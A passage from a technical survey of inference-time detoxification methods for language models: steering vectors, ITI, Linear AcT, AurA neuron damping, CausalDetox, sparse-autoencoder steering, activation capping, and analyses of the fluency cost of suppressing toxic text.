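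An operator can replace a safety adapter without changing the base model, but updating the base model is a problem because it changes the activations the adapter was trained on. None of these studies tested whether a module still works after such an update. Krishna and colleagues trained new adapters for each model, and training on Mistral and Gemma was so unstable that they ran it three times and kept the best result. On eight high-end GPUs, preparing a ladder network took up to two days. Training it as a detector usually took another two to three hours, and training an adapter to steer took 15 to 25 hours. This takes much less compute than retraining a large model, but an operator whose supplier releases a new version every few months would have to repeat it each time.

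## Shifting activations with steering vectors

A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers, the same length as an activation, that the software adds to the model's activations as the model generates text. This takes almost no computation. The modules described so far all learn their weights by gradient training, but making a steering vector requires only example texts and some averaging.

### The basic algorithm

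1. Collect toxic and non-toxic texts.
2. Run the frozen model on each text and record the activation at a chosen layer, usually at the last token.
3. Average the activations of each group and subtract the toxic mean from the non-toxic mean.
4. At every token the model generates, add this difference, multiplied by the control strength α, to the activation at the same layer.

As a formula, with h for the activation and μ for the means,

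v = μ(non-toxic) − μ(toxic)

h ← h + αv

Suppose each activation had only two numbers. Two toxic texts have activations (0, 5) and (2, 5), with a mean of (1, 5). Two non-toxic texts have (4, 0) and (4, 2), with a mean of (4, 1). Subtracting the toxic mean from the non-toxic mean gives the steering vector, (3, −4). If a hostile prompt produces an activation of (2, 5), adding the vector at a strength of 0.5 changes it to (3.5, 3), and a strength of 1 changes it to (5, 1), close to the non-toxic texts. A strength of 4 gives (14, −11), which is far from both groups.

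The method assumes that toxicity corresponds to roughly the same direction in every context. SASA's linear classifier relied on a similar assumption to score tokens. Steering also requires that the direction influence toxicity, which a direction that predicts toxicity doesn't necessarily do.

The effect of a steering vector also depends on the layer where it is added. Adding a fixed vector after the last layer works much like the soft blacklist in the LM-Steer tests, which ignores context. If the vector is added at a middle layer, the remaining layers combine it with what they compute from the text, so its effect on a word can vary from sentence to sentence.

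### Better directions and smaller targets

Activation addition, an early version of the method, computes the vector from contrasting prompts. Contrastive activation addition (CAA) averages the differences over many pairs of examples, which *CircuitSteer* (Saadatinia, Razmara et al., 2026) describes as more robust. When the two texts in each pair are matched, subtracting one from the other removes what they have in common. If every toxic example were about football and every clean one about gardening, the vector would also steer the model towards gardening. Averaging the paired differences gives the same result as subtracting the two group means, so the benefit comes from the matched examples rather than the formula.

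Inference-time intervention (ITI) changes a smaller part of the model. The attention step in each layer consists of several heads, which read the earlier text separately and each produce their own output. ITI trains a linear classifier on every head's output, keeps the heads whose classifiers are most accurate, and shifts only those:

z ← z + α · σ · v

Here z is the head's output and σ is the standard deviation of that output along the direction v. If v has length 1, α is the number of standard deviations by which the output shifts. The direction can come from the classifier's weights or from the difference of means. ITI was designed to make answers more truthful, and other researchers later applied it to toxicity.

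Adding a vector moves every activation by the same amount, so it can't correct for a difference in how widely toxic and non-toxic activations spread. Linear AcT, described in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (2024), maps the whole toxic distribution onto the non-toxic one. It fits a straight line, ωa + β, for each number a in the activation. Suppose the number has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 for toxic texts, and a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5 for non-toxic texts. The line is then 0.5a − 1, which maps 3 to 0.5. Both values are one standard deviation above their group's mean. Subtracting the difference in means would instead map 3 to 1, which is two standard deviations above the non-toxic mean.

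The control strength λ sets how far along this map each activation moves, from no change at 0 to the full map at 1. Linear AcT reduced toxicity by a factor of up to 7.5 on Gemma 2 2B and 4.3 on Llama 3 8B, with little effect on perplexity or on MMLU, the exam benchmark. It worked best at λ = 1, as the theory predicts, so operators have less need to search for a good strength. A version that only shifts the means did about as well, so matching the spread seems to add little for toxicity.

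### Damping expert neurons

*Whispering Experts* (Suau, Delobelle and colleagues, 2024) introduces AurA, a method that reduces existing signals instead of adding a new one. AurA acts on single neurons in the feedforward networks. Each neuron produces one number per token, and the researchers call a neuron an expert if it responds more strongly to toxic text than to other text.

To find them, they ran each model on 500 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic comments and recorded every neuron's highest response to each comment. They then treated the neuron as a toxicity detector and computed its AUC, the score used earlier to compare safety adapters. AurA multiplies the output of every neuron with an AUC above 0.5 by

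1 − 2 · (AUC − 0.5)

A neuron with an AUC of 0.6 keeps 80% of its output, one with 0.9 keeps 20%, and a perfect detector, with an AUC of 1, keeps none. Damping barely changes an output that is already near zero, so it has the most effect when the neuron is active. The operator does not need to choose a damping strength. The operator can also build the multiplication into a copy of the model's weights, so that generation runs at normal speed.

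The table compares AurA with setting a limited number of expert neurons to zero. The toxicity scores use the *RealToxicityPrompts* data and an open classifier in place of Perspective. Perplexity measures how well each model predicts Wikipedia text.

| Model | Toxicity: unmodified | Zeroing | AurA | Perplexity: unmodified | Zeroing | AurA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.382 | 0.348 | 0.289 | 29.1 | 28.9 | 28.1 |
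| Falcon-7B | 0.382 | 0.346 | 0.180 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 9.5 |
| MPT-7B | 0.333 | 0.290 | 0.187 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.379 | 0.131 | 0.218 | 6.0 | 7.9 | 8.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.380 | 0.103 | 0.173 | 6.2 | 6.8 | 7.0 |
| Falcon-40B | 0.395 | 0.389 | 0.243 | 7.4 | 7.4 | 7.6 |

AurA lowered toxicity on every model, including one with 40 billion parameters. On Llama 2 and Mistral, however, zeroing neurons reduced toxicity further, with slightly lower perplexity. On Llama 2, zeroing also lowered accuracy on common-sense questions from 53% to 49%. Zeroing also requires the operator to find the right number of neurons for each model. On MPT-7B, zeroing more than about 2,000 neurons raised both perplexity and toxicity.

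Damping random neurons raised perplexity and left toxicity almost unchanged, which shows that the choice of neurons matters. The PPLM study lacked this kind of control experiment. The perplexity figures are weaker evidence about fluency because they measure how well the damped model predicts encyclopedia articles, not whether its own continuations of hostile prompts make sense.

AurA uses the same factors for every text. *LLM Braces* (Shen and Huang, 2025) trains a small module that reweights feedforward neurons' contributions by their relevance to the current text or to a desired style.

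### CausalDetox: choosing heads and building local vectors

ITI selects the attention heads whose classifiers best detect toxicity. But a head can detect toxicity well without contributing to toxic output, for example because it tracks a topic that often attracts abuse. In *CausalDetox*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to select the heads that cause toxic output.

Their criterion is the probability of necessity and sufficiency. For a feature that is either present or absent, it is the probability that the text would be toxic with the feature and non-toxic without it. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same text, so the researchers estimate a lower bound from ordinary data:

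1. They record the outputs of all heads for toxic and non-toxic texts.
2. They train a small network to compress these outputs into 32 numbers, c, which stand for whatever the heads share, such as topic and style.
3. For each head, they fit a linear model that predicts toxicity from the head's output and c.
4. They score the head and keep those with the highest scores.

For text i, let sᵢ be the part of the prediction that comes from the head and uᵢ the part that comes from c, both measured from their averages. With σ² as the variance of the prediction error, the score is

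(1/2σ²) · Σᵢ (sᵢ² + 2sᵢuᵢ)

A head scores highly if its output changes the predicted toxicity a lot, especially in the same direction as the shared factors. The calculation still uses correlations in recorded data, and Wang and colleagues say they do not claim full causal identification, although the method's name suggests a stronger claim.

The basic version adds one fixed vector per head, as ITI does. A second version builds a new vector for each input, because an ethnic slur and a sexist joke may not share a direction. It finds the stored examples most similar to the input and averages their differences between non-toxic and toxic versions, giving more weight to closer matches. It then blends this local vector with the global one:

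v = (1 − λ) · v(local) + λ · v(global)

With λ = 0.25, the result is three-quarters local. The blend keeps a few odd neighbours from determining the whole shift.

The researchers tested the fixed vectors on four instruction-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The ToxiGen and ImplicitHate sets contain paraphrases written by another language model, not the original texts, while ParaDetox pairs toxic sentences with clean versions written by people. The table averages the four models' results, and toxicity is the mean Detoxify score.

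| Data | Toxicity: unmodified | ITI | CausalDetox | Perplexity: unmodified | ITI | CausalDetox |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 11.0 | 13.1 | 11.8 |
| ImplicitHate | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 15.1 | 16.8 | 15.6 |
| ParaDetox | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 11.9 | 13.1 | 12.7 |

CausalDetox had a lower toxicity score than ITI in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, so the new way of choosing heads probably helps, but the advantage is small. The largest gap, which the paper's abstract reports as a "5.34%" improvement, is 0.0534 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two people also rated 60 texts per method from Llama 3 8B. The average toxicity rating fell from 0.240 without steering to 0.203 with ITI and 0.184 with CausalDetox. The difference between ITI and CausalDetox is equivalent to about one text in 60, and the full drop from no steering to CausalDetox is equivalent to only three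 or four.

Input-specific vectors added little over the global vector. On Llama 3 8B and ToxiGen, the best input-specific setting, which used 256 neighbours, lowered toxicity from 0.183 to 0.173 but raised perplexity from 13.0 to 14.8. With 64 neighbours, toxicity was 0.236, much worse than with the global vector. Searching for neighbours also delays every request.

### Steering with sparse autoencoder features

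A difference of means combines everything that separates the two groups of texts. Sparse autoencoders can break it into parts. An autoencoder is a small network that converts an activation into a longer list of numbers and then reconstructs the activation from that list. Training makes the list sparse, so only a few of its entries, called features, are above zero for any one token. Each feature has its own direction in the model's activations, and researchers can often tell what it represents by reading the texts that activate it. To suppress a feature such as "insult", the software subtracts its direction from the activation.

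Features of the same concept may point in different directions in different layers, so steering several layers at once can produce conflicting shifts. CircuitSteer, by Saadatinia and colleagues, links features across layers to avoid this. It connects a feature to one in the next examined layer if both are active on the same text and their directions have a cosine similarity above 0.10. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, so the threshold excludes only pairs whose directions are nearly perpendicular or opposed.

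CircuitSteer then scores each link by its frequency on toxic prompts minus its frequency on benign ones. A link that appears on 40% of toxic prompts and 5% of benign prompts scores 0.35. The method keeps the 30 highest-scoring links, averages the directions of the linked features in each layer, and subtracts a multiple of that average as the model generates text. It requires no training of its own, but it needs autoencoders already trained for the model.

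The table shows how much each method lowered the average Detoxify score on 100 prompts, half of them benign. The number in brackets is the steered model's perplexity divided by the unsteered model's. For each method, the researchers reported the steering strength that lowered the score most while keeping this ratio between 0.01 and 1.5. A dash means no strength with a ratio in that range lowered the score by at least 0.02. SAE-SSV, another method based on sparse autoencoders, steers a single layer.

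| Model and prompts | CAA, several layers | ITI | SAE-SSV | CircuitSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, *RealToxicityPrompts* | 0.070 (0.95) | 0.119 (1.12) | 0.044 (0.95) | 0.113 (1.32) |
| Gemma 2 2B, Jigsaw comments | – | 0.027 (1.04) | – | 0.072 (0.93) |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, *RealToxicityPrompts* | 0.114 (0.83) | – | 0.125 (0.34) | 0.128 (0.51) |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Jigsaw comments | 0.060 (0.85) | 0.077 (0.41) | 0.045 (0.45) | 0.034 (0.60) |

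CircuitSteer produced an acceptable result in all four tests, but the largest reduction in only two. The paper describes it as the only method that consistently preserves fluency, but this claim depends on accepting very low perplexity ratios. A ratio of 0.51 means that the steered text was about twice as predictable as unsteered output, which could be a sign of repetition or of a few incoherent texts inflating the unsteered average. Saadatinia and colleagues chose the limits on acceptable ratios after checking samples with a language model and by hand, but a lower limit of 0.01 excludes almost nothing.

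Their own tests also raise doubts about whether toxicity control needs linked features. On Gemma with *RealToxicityPrompts*, the full method lowered toxicity by 0.075 at a fixed strength. The reduction was 0.088 without the similarity requirement and 0.062 with a random projection in place of the trained autoencoder. On Llama, steering one layer worked as well as steering several, although the random projection failed. The evidence for linking features is stronger for sycophancy (the tendency to agree with the user), because every simplified version failed on Gemma.

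### Varying the strength with the context

Adding a fixed vector moves harmless activations too. In the two-number example, a strength of 1 moves a friendly text's activation from (5, 1) to (8, −3), further from both groups than it started. Several methods therefore calculate the strength from each activation.

Contextual linear activation steering (CLAS), which Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, learns a second vector, c, for each layer. The first vector, d, still sets the direction of the shift, and c determines its size:

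h ← h + (c · [h, 1]) · d

The brackets mean that the software appends a 1 to the activation, so c can include a constant. With c = (0, 0.25, −0.25), the hostile activation (2, 5) gets a strength of 0.25 × 5 − 0.25 = 1, and the friendly activation (5, 1) gets a strength of 0. Hsu and colleagues keep the model frozen and train c on ten prompts with suitable answers.

Across 11 tasks, CLAS averaged 83.6% accuracy on Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 73.8% for a fixed steering strength. In ToxicChat, the only task about toxicity, the model is steered towards refusing unsafe requests. CLAS scored 94.5% on this task and the fixed strength scored 95.0%, averaged over four models. The fixed strength left almost no room for improvement, and the task doesn't measure toxic wording, so it is unclear whether CLAS would help with detoxification.

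In a side experiment, they replaced d with a random direction and trained c as before. On six of the 11 tasks, including ToxicChat, the results were competitive with those from a direction extracted from labelled texts. For every method in this section, successful steering is therefore weak evidence that a vector represents the concept it is named after.

Conditional activation steering, which Lee and colleagues published in 2024, uses a simpler rule. As Hsu and colleagues describe it, a gate at each layer is either on or off, and the software adds a vector of fixed strength only when the gate is on:

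h ← h + g · αv, where g is 0 or 1

The gate is a detector, so its false alarms matter in the same way as those of the safety adapters in the previous section. Another method, DSAS, replaces the on-off gate with a probability between 0 and 1. In tests by Hsu and colleagues, it was about as accurate as a fixed strength, or less accurate. But those tests used prompts where steering was wanted, so they did not measure how well DSAS leaves other prompts alone, which is the main purpose of a gate.

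A gate can also respond to unfamiliarity. COBRAS, from Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, compares each prompt's activation with the examples used to prepare the steering. If few of them are nearby, it weakens the shift or leaves it out. An arithmetic question then passes through unsteered even if its activation happens to lie on the toxic side. COBRAS also reduces the strength for activations that already point in the wanted direction, using the factor

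1 / (1 + exp(2κ · cos))

where cos is the cosine similarity between the activation and the wanted direction. With κ = 2, the factor is 0.88 at a similarity of −0.5 and 0.12 at 0.5.

### Why a large shift damages the text

The layers after the intervention learned to process activations that the model produced during training. A large shift can give them activations unlike any of those, which they have not learned to turn into sensible text.

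A strong shift can also erase the differences between contexts. In the example, the hostile activation (2, 5) and the friendly one (5, 1) are 57 degrees apart. After a shift of strength 4, they become (14, −11) and (17, −15), only 3 degrees apart. Later layers then receive almost the same signal regardless of the text, which may explain why strongly steered models repeat themselves.

The lengths of activations give an idea of how narrow their normal range is. Dalili and colleagues measured the length, or norm, of the last token's activation on a set of questions. In the four models they studied, the standard deviation within a layer was only 2.5% to 7.3% of the average. Adding a perpendicular vector half as long as the activation makes the result 12% longer, which would put an activation of average length 1.6 to 4.7 standard deviations above the average.

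Wang and colleagues used ParaDetox to measure the effect of excessive steering strength. They also had a language model grade fluency on a three-point scale, where higher is better.

| Model | Heads steered | Strength | Toxicity | Perplexity | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 18 | 2 | 0.289 | 9.5 | 1.79 |
| Mistral-7B | 18 | 5 | 0.046 | 71.8 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3 8B | 72 | 5 | 0.323 | 14.0 | 1.28 |
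| Llama 3 8B | 72 | 10 | 0.011 | 29.9 | 0.45 |

The lowest toxicity scores come from incoherent text. The safe steering strength depends on the model. A strength of 5 on 18 heads broke Mistral's output but caused no comparable damage in Qwen-7B. Anthropic reported mixed results when it steered its own models with 29 features related to social bias, and found a limited "sweet spot" of usable strengths.

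### Keeping activations within their normal range

Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip Per Token*, combine three safeguards when they steer with sparse autoencoder features. The first restores the activation's original length after the shift:

h′ ← h′ · ‖h‖ / ‖h′‖

where h is the activation before steering and h′ the activation after it. In the example, this shortens (14, −11) to (4.2, −3.3). The length is normal again, but the second number is still lower than in any of the example texts, so a normal length does not guarantee a normal activation.

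The second safeguard, clamping, limits the activation's projection onto the steering direction, which measures how far the activation extends that way. If v has length 1, the projection is s = h′ · v, and the software replaces it with the nearest value in an allowed range, here 0 to 40:

h′ ← h′ + (clamp(s) − s) · v

The third is a repetition penalty, which lowers the logits of tokens the model has already used and does not change the activations.

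On part of the toxicity test with Gemma 2 2B, the safeguards lowered perplexity from about 82 to 30 and cut repetition to roughly a third of its level without them. Eshraghi and colleagues switched all three safeguards on or off together, so the contribution of each is unknown. The repetition penalty may account for much of the drop in repetition. Eshraghi and colleagues say the improvement did not come from weaker steering, because they applied the same shift in both cases. But clamping can cancel part of a shift, and they compared only perplexity and repetition. Toxicity scores for both versions would make their claim more convincing.

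The paper's main proposal is to steer only some tokens, adding the vector at each token with probability p. On Llama 3.1 8B, steering half the tokens kept over 95% of the reduction in toxicity. On Gemma 2 2B, toxicity fell by 0.12 at p = 0.1, 0.24 at p = 0.5 and 0.26 at p = 0.9, while perplexity and repetition rose with p. Later tokens attend to the keys and values of steered ones, which probably helps the effect persist. The experiment used a temperature of 0.1, so it doesn't show how the method behaves with more random sampling.

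Capping differs from these safeguards because it needs no separate shift. Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, identify a direction that separates a chat model's usual assistant manner from the other characters it can play. They then set a minimum, τ, for the projection of each activation onto that direction:

h ← h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

If the projection is already at least τ, the minimum in the formula is 0 and the activation stays the same. Otherwise, the formula raises the projection to exactly τ. In the toxicity example, the steering vector scaled to length 1 is (0.6, −0.8), and the average non-toxic text has a projection of 1.6. With τ = 1.6, the hostile activation (2, 5) has a projection of −2.8 and moves to (4.64, 1.48), near the non-toxic texts. The friendly activation (5, 1) has a projection of 2.2 and does not move.

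Anthropic, which developed the method, says that constantly steering the model towards the assistant could reduce harmful answers but might also make it less capable. Lu and colleagues set τ at the 25th percentile of projections in a large collection of responses, including many in which the model was playing a role, a value close to the average for ordinary assistant answers. They capped eight of the 64 layers in Qwen3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. Both models are much larger than those in most detoxification studies.

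The test used 1,100 prompts that asked the model to adopt a harmful character and then made a harmful request. Capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional understanding. The researchers chose the layers and the cap by comparing results on these same kinds of test, so the reduction may be somewhat overstated. The test also measured help with harmful requests and did not directly measure toxic wording. A cap on a toxicity direction would be easy to build but would need its own test.

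The normal range also depends on the language. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that caps calibrated on English do not transfer to other languages. If a model's ordinary answers in another language lie below the English minimum, the cap changes them even when nothing is wrong with them.

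## What suppression costs in fluency

In most of the results so far, a control that lowered toxicity also raised perplexity. A model that stops writing toxic text has to write something else, so its output must change to some extent. The smallest possible change depends only on how often the model was toxic to begin with.

### The smallest possible change

Suppose a share q of a model's continuations of some prompt is toxic. An ideal control would delete these and keep the others in their original proportions. The clean texts had a total probability of 1 − q, so the probability of each one rises by a factor of 1/(1 − q). The KL divergence, which PPLM also uses, is the average of ln(new probability / old probability) over the new distribution. Here the ratio is the same for every text, so

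KL(new ‖ original) = −ln(1 − q)

The unit is the nat, which simply means that the logarithm is the natural one.

| Toxic share q | Smallest possible KL divergence | Increase in each clean text's probability |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.03 nats | 1.03 times |
| 30% | 0.36 nats | 1.43 times |
| 95% | 3.0 nats | 20 times |

Any control that removes all toxic text must change the model at least as much as the ideal one, which removes only the toxic text and rescales the probabilities of the rest. If the original model produces toxic text with probability q, the KL divergence of any toxicity-free distribution from the original is −ln(1 − q) plus its divergence from the ideal distribution, and that second term is never negative.

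KL divergence measures how much a control changes the model's output distribution, which can change without the writing getting worse. The ideal control produces only texts that the model could already have written, so it introduces no new errors. It can still lower the average quality if the clean texts are worse than the toxic ones. If a hateful prompt leads to toxic text 95% of the time, the other 5% may include many incoherent replies and abrupt changes of subject, and the control makes each of those clean texts 20 times as likely. This may partly explain why ADLM, the added transformer block, often answered toxic prompts incoherently.

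### Why real controls change more

Real classifiers also flag harmless text. Suppose 3% of a model's texts are toxic, and a filter catches 90% of those but also rejects 10% of the clean ones. It rejects 12.4% of all texts, so the KL divergence of the filtered distribution from the original is −ln(0.876), or 0.13 nats. That is more than four times the 0.03 nats a perfect filter would produce, and 0.3% of the remaining texts are still toxic.

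Controls that work token by token also have to act before a text is complete. Such a control would reproduce the ideal distribution exactly if it could perfectly forecast how likely each partial text was to turn toxic, but without that forecast it may act too late. Suppose a model begins half its sentences with "You are very" and half with "You are such", and these turn toxic 10% and 90% of the time, respectively. Half of all the texts are toxic, so removing them requires a KL divergence from the original model of at least 0.69 nats, and the ideal control would begin 90% of sentences with "You are very". A control that reacts only to the insult itself leaves the two openings equally common, so after "You are such" it has to make the few clean endings ten times as likely. Its KL divergence is the average of −ln(0.9) and −ln(0.1), or 1.20 nats.

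A control that is always on also changes harmless text, and the changes add up over the length of the text. If a steering vector shifts the next-token distribution by an average of 0.02 nats per token, it shifts a 200-token answer by 4 nats. An ideal control would shift the distribution by only 3 nats for a prompt with 95% toxic continuations, and by zero for a prompt with none. Conditional control leaves text unchanged wherever its detector correctly classifies it as safe.

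### Trading suppression against closeness

An operator may accept some toxic text in return for a smaller change. Let r(x) be a score for how acceptable a text x is, p the original distribution and p′ the new one. The operator then looks for the p′ that maximises

average of r(x) under p′ − β · KL(p′ ‖ p)

where β is the price of moving away from the original model. The solution is

p′(x) = p(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

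where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. To check this, call the solution p\*. The quantity to maximise equals β · ln Z − β · KL(p′ ‖ p\*) for any p′. The first term is fixed, and the second is zero only when p′ equals p\*. SASA applies the same formula to single tokens. Its β, like RAD's, is the control strength, whereas here a smaller β means stronger control.

Suppose r is 0 for clean texts and −1 for toxic ones. The formula then multiplies the weight of every toxic text by exp(−1/β). The table shows the result for a model that initially produces toxic text 30% of the time.

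| β | Toxic share left | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 30% | 0 |
| 1 | 13.6% | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 0.19 |
| 0.25 | 0.8% | 0.32 |
| Close to 0 | 0% | 0.36 |

Lowering β gradually moves the model from its unmodified behavior to complete suppression of toxic text. At β = 1, the control has removed more than half the toxic text, with about a fifth of the fluency loss that complete suppression causes. Nearly half of the total loss comes from reducing toxic text from 5.5% to zero. The first reductions have an especially small effect on fluency. Going from 30% to 25% toxic text causes a loss of 0.006 nats and going from 30% to 20% causes a loss of 0.026, so twice the reduction causes about four times the loss.

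No control can reach a point below this curve. To measure how far above it a real control lies, researchers could sample texts from the steered model and average ln(p′/p) over them. Most detoxification studies instead report perplexity, which doesn't separate the unavoidable part of the change from the rest.

In practice, r is usually a classifier's score, which also differs between harmless texts. Past a certain strength, the control therefore mostly shifts probability among harmless texts. In RAD's tests, for example, the highest strength raised perplexity sharply but lowered toxicity probability only a little further.

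### Linear benefit and quadratic harm

A steering vector does not follow the ideal curve, because it shifts activations without calculating which texts to remove. But in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024) argue that a small amount of steering is a good tradeoff here too. They measure behaviour with a score B, the probability of a wanted response minus that of an unwanted one, which runs from −1 to 1. They measure helpfulness as the probability of a correct answer to an unrelated question.

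Their argument rests on three assumptions:

1. The vectors added at earlier layers change the final activation by an amount proportional to the control strength α.
2. This change separates wanted from unwanted answers. It raises the logit of every wanted answer by more than that of any unwanted one, with a minimum gap that grows with α.
3. For unrelated questions, the change is random with respect to the most likely answers, so it is as likely to favour a wrong answer as the right one.

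The first two assumptions give a lower bound on behaviour, with B₀ as the score before steering:

B ≥ tanh(kα + artanh B₀)

The constant k combines the gap in the second assumption with the rate of change in the first. The proof gives half this slope, which affects the scale but not the shape. The formula means that the odds of an unwanted response fall at least as fast as exp(−2kα). This is the same weighting as in the previous section, with 1/β = 2kα.

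The first and third assumptions give an upper bound on helpfulness, with P₀ as the original probability of a correct answer:

P(correct) ≤ P₀ / [P₀ + (1 − P₀) · a · (1 + b²α²/2)]

Here b measures the size of the random changes to the logits, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that loosens the bound.

Harm grows roughly with the square of the steering strength α because random changes to the logits largely cancel on average. Suppose steering is equally likely to raise or lower a wrong answer's logit by 0.1 relative to the right one. The wrong answer's weight is then multiplied by 1.105 or 0.905, an average gain of 0.5%. If the change is 0.5, the factors are 1.649 and 0.607, and the average gain is 12.8%, so a change five times as large does about 25 times as much harm. Changes to the behaviour that the vector targets all point the same way, so they don't cancel, and the benefit starts out proportional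 to α.

The table gives both bounds for B₀ = −0.5, P₀ = 0.8, k = 1, b = 0.5 and a = 1.

| Strength α | Behaviour score, at least | Probability of a correct answer, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | −0.05 | 0.795 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.57 |

Up to a strength of 1, behaviour improves greatly and helpfulness hardly changes. Raising the strength from 2 to 4 adds only 0.1 to the behaviour score and lowers the probability of a correct answer by 0.16.

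However, the theorems alone do not guarantee that small doses are safe. The second gives only an upper limit on the steered model's helpfulness, which could fall much faster. It also holds only with probability 1 − 2/T, where T is the number of likely answers considered, so the probability is 80% for ten answers. The benefit is linear from the start only if the model already behaves acceptably some of the time. If B₀ is −0.98, a strength of 0.5 raises the guaranteed score by just 0.03, compared with 0.45 in the table. Small doses may therefore do little for the prompts that most reliably produce abuse.

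The evidence that weak steering does little damage comes mainly from experiments. Wolf and colleagues steered Llama 2 13B, a base model, towards refusing harmful requests and disagreeing with racist statements, and steered the chat version the opposite way. They also measured how often the steered models correctly answered exam questions on international law, medical genetics and computer science. A steering strength of 2.5 was enough to turn the behaviour score from negative to positive, with only a modest loss of accuracy. As expected, accuracy peaked near zero strength and fell faster as the strength grew in either direction. Scores on programming problems followed the same pattern.

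The theory predicts the shape of these curves better than their steepness. Direct measurements of the models' activations put k between 0.1 and 0.4, while fitting the behaviour curves required values from 0.5 to 3. The third assumption held up for exam questions, where the changes to the ten most likely answers were roughly random. It is less plausible for a question about the history of a slur, because such a question is closely related to the behaviour the vector targets. The tests also measured accuracy on multiple-choice questions, and a model can lose fluency before that accuracy falls.

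*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) derives how next-token probabilities change with the steering strength α, assuming that the model has learned its training data's probabilities exactly. As α increases, tokens unrelated to the target concept begin to lose probability while the target's tokens are still gaining it.

### Judging fluency directly

*On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) compares five controls on two tasks. In the injection task, the model must write about a given concept, such as carrots, and in the removal task it must avoid toxicity. The controls are an instruction in the prompt, fine-tuning with a LoRA adapter, and three of the activation methods described earlier (ITI, CAA and Linear AcT). The paper tests base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3 with 0.6, 8 and 14 billion parameters and SmolLM3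 with 3 billion.

For injection, another language model wrote 400 sentences about each of 60 concepts. LoRA learned from these sentences, and the activation methods contrasted them with sentences about the other concepts. The steered models then continued generic prompts such as "Describe a place" for up to 100 tokens, with 1,000 continuations for each combination of concept, control and model.

To remove toxicity, the activation methods contrasted 356 very toxic texts from *RealToxicityPrompts* with 379 clean ones. LoRA was trained on 455 texts that began with a very toxic prompt and continued harmlessly, because its training requires examples of how to respond to such prompts. The instructions asked for harmless, respectful or friendly text. The test used prompts from Thoroughly Engineered Toxicity, a collection designed to draw out toxic answers.

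OLMo 2, a 32-billion-parameter language model, graded every text from 0 to 2 for success at the task. It also graded the injection texts for fluency and for following the generic prompt. To check its grades, the researchers graded 1,200 injection texts and 200 removal texts without knowing which control had produced each one. The table reports Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

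| Grade | Kappa | Identical grades |
|---|---|---|
| Concept present | 0.78 | 84% |
| Fluency | 0.62 | 85% |
| Follows the prompt | 0.46 | 69% |
| Toxicity removed | 0.86 | 86% |

The judge was least reliable at deciding whether a text followed its prompt. When asked to "explain a belief", a model might define the word "belief", which the judge accepted but the researchers usually didn't. The researchers' average agreement with one another was 0.82 on the 30 texts they all graded, so the judge was about as reliable as a person on toxicity but less reliable on fluency.

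On the injection task, instructions and LoRA were best at both including the concept and keeping the text fluent. When an activation method succeeded on a base model, fluency dropped sharply, often because the text repeated itself. Linear AcT, for example, made SmolLM3 write "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot" over and over. Of the three activation methods, CAA best balanced including the concept with fluency.

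On the removal task, the order reversed. All three activation methods removed more toxicity than the instructions or LoRA, often by a large margin. This favours steering for suppressing inappropriate text. However, the researchers chose LoRA's settings by testing them on injected concepts, so other settings might have removed more toxicity. More importantly, the fluency grades come from the injection task. The study therefore doesn't show how fluent the steered models were after their toxicity had fallen, and removing more toxicity may have made their text worse.

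Steering also worked less well on instruction-tuned models. On the injection task it almost completely failed, and most continuations were indistinguishable from the unsteered model's. Toxicity still fell, though sometimes only a little. Steering was also less effective on larger Qwen models. Much of the detoxification literature reports results from small base models. If both trends continue, those results will overstate what a simple steering vector can do for a large chat assistant.

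### Perplexity and repetition

Macocco and colleagues also compared measures that take less computation with the judge's grades. They averaged each measure for each of the 48 combinations of model and control, including the unsteered models, and compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two rankings match and 0 if they are unrelated. An ordinary toxicity classifier had a correlation of 0.96 with the judge's toxicity grades. Perplexity, computed with a separate 13-billion-parameter model, had a correlation of 0 with the judge's fluency grades, while the type-token ratio, calculated the same way as the Dist-1 measure of variety, had a correlation of 0.81.

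Some of the study's examples illustrate the difference. The perplexities are the published ones, and the ratios come from counting the words.

| Text | Perplexity | Type-token ratio |
|---|---|---|
| "Carrots are carrot", six times | 4.3 | 0.17 |
| Two plain sentences about carrots and vitamin A | 5.2 | 0.58 |
| The opening of a story about a young rabbit | 17.5 | 0.90 |
| "What is the sound of the carrot?" | 50.3 | 0.86 |

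The loop has the lowest perplexity of the four. The short question is grammatical but unusual, and a short text provides little context for predicting any word.

Perplexity may be more useful than a correlation of zero suggests. The 48 combinations mix base and instruction-tuned models. The instruction-tuned models tended to write shorter texts with a richer vocabulary, which raised perplexity even though the judge rated the texts highly fluent. Comparing several strengths of one control on one model avoids this problem. A steep rise in perplexity as the strength increases is still a warning sign, but a fall is much harder to interpret, as with CircuitSteer's results on Llama.

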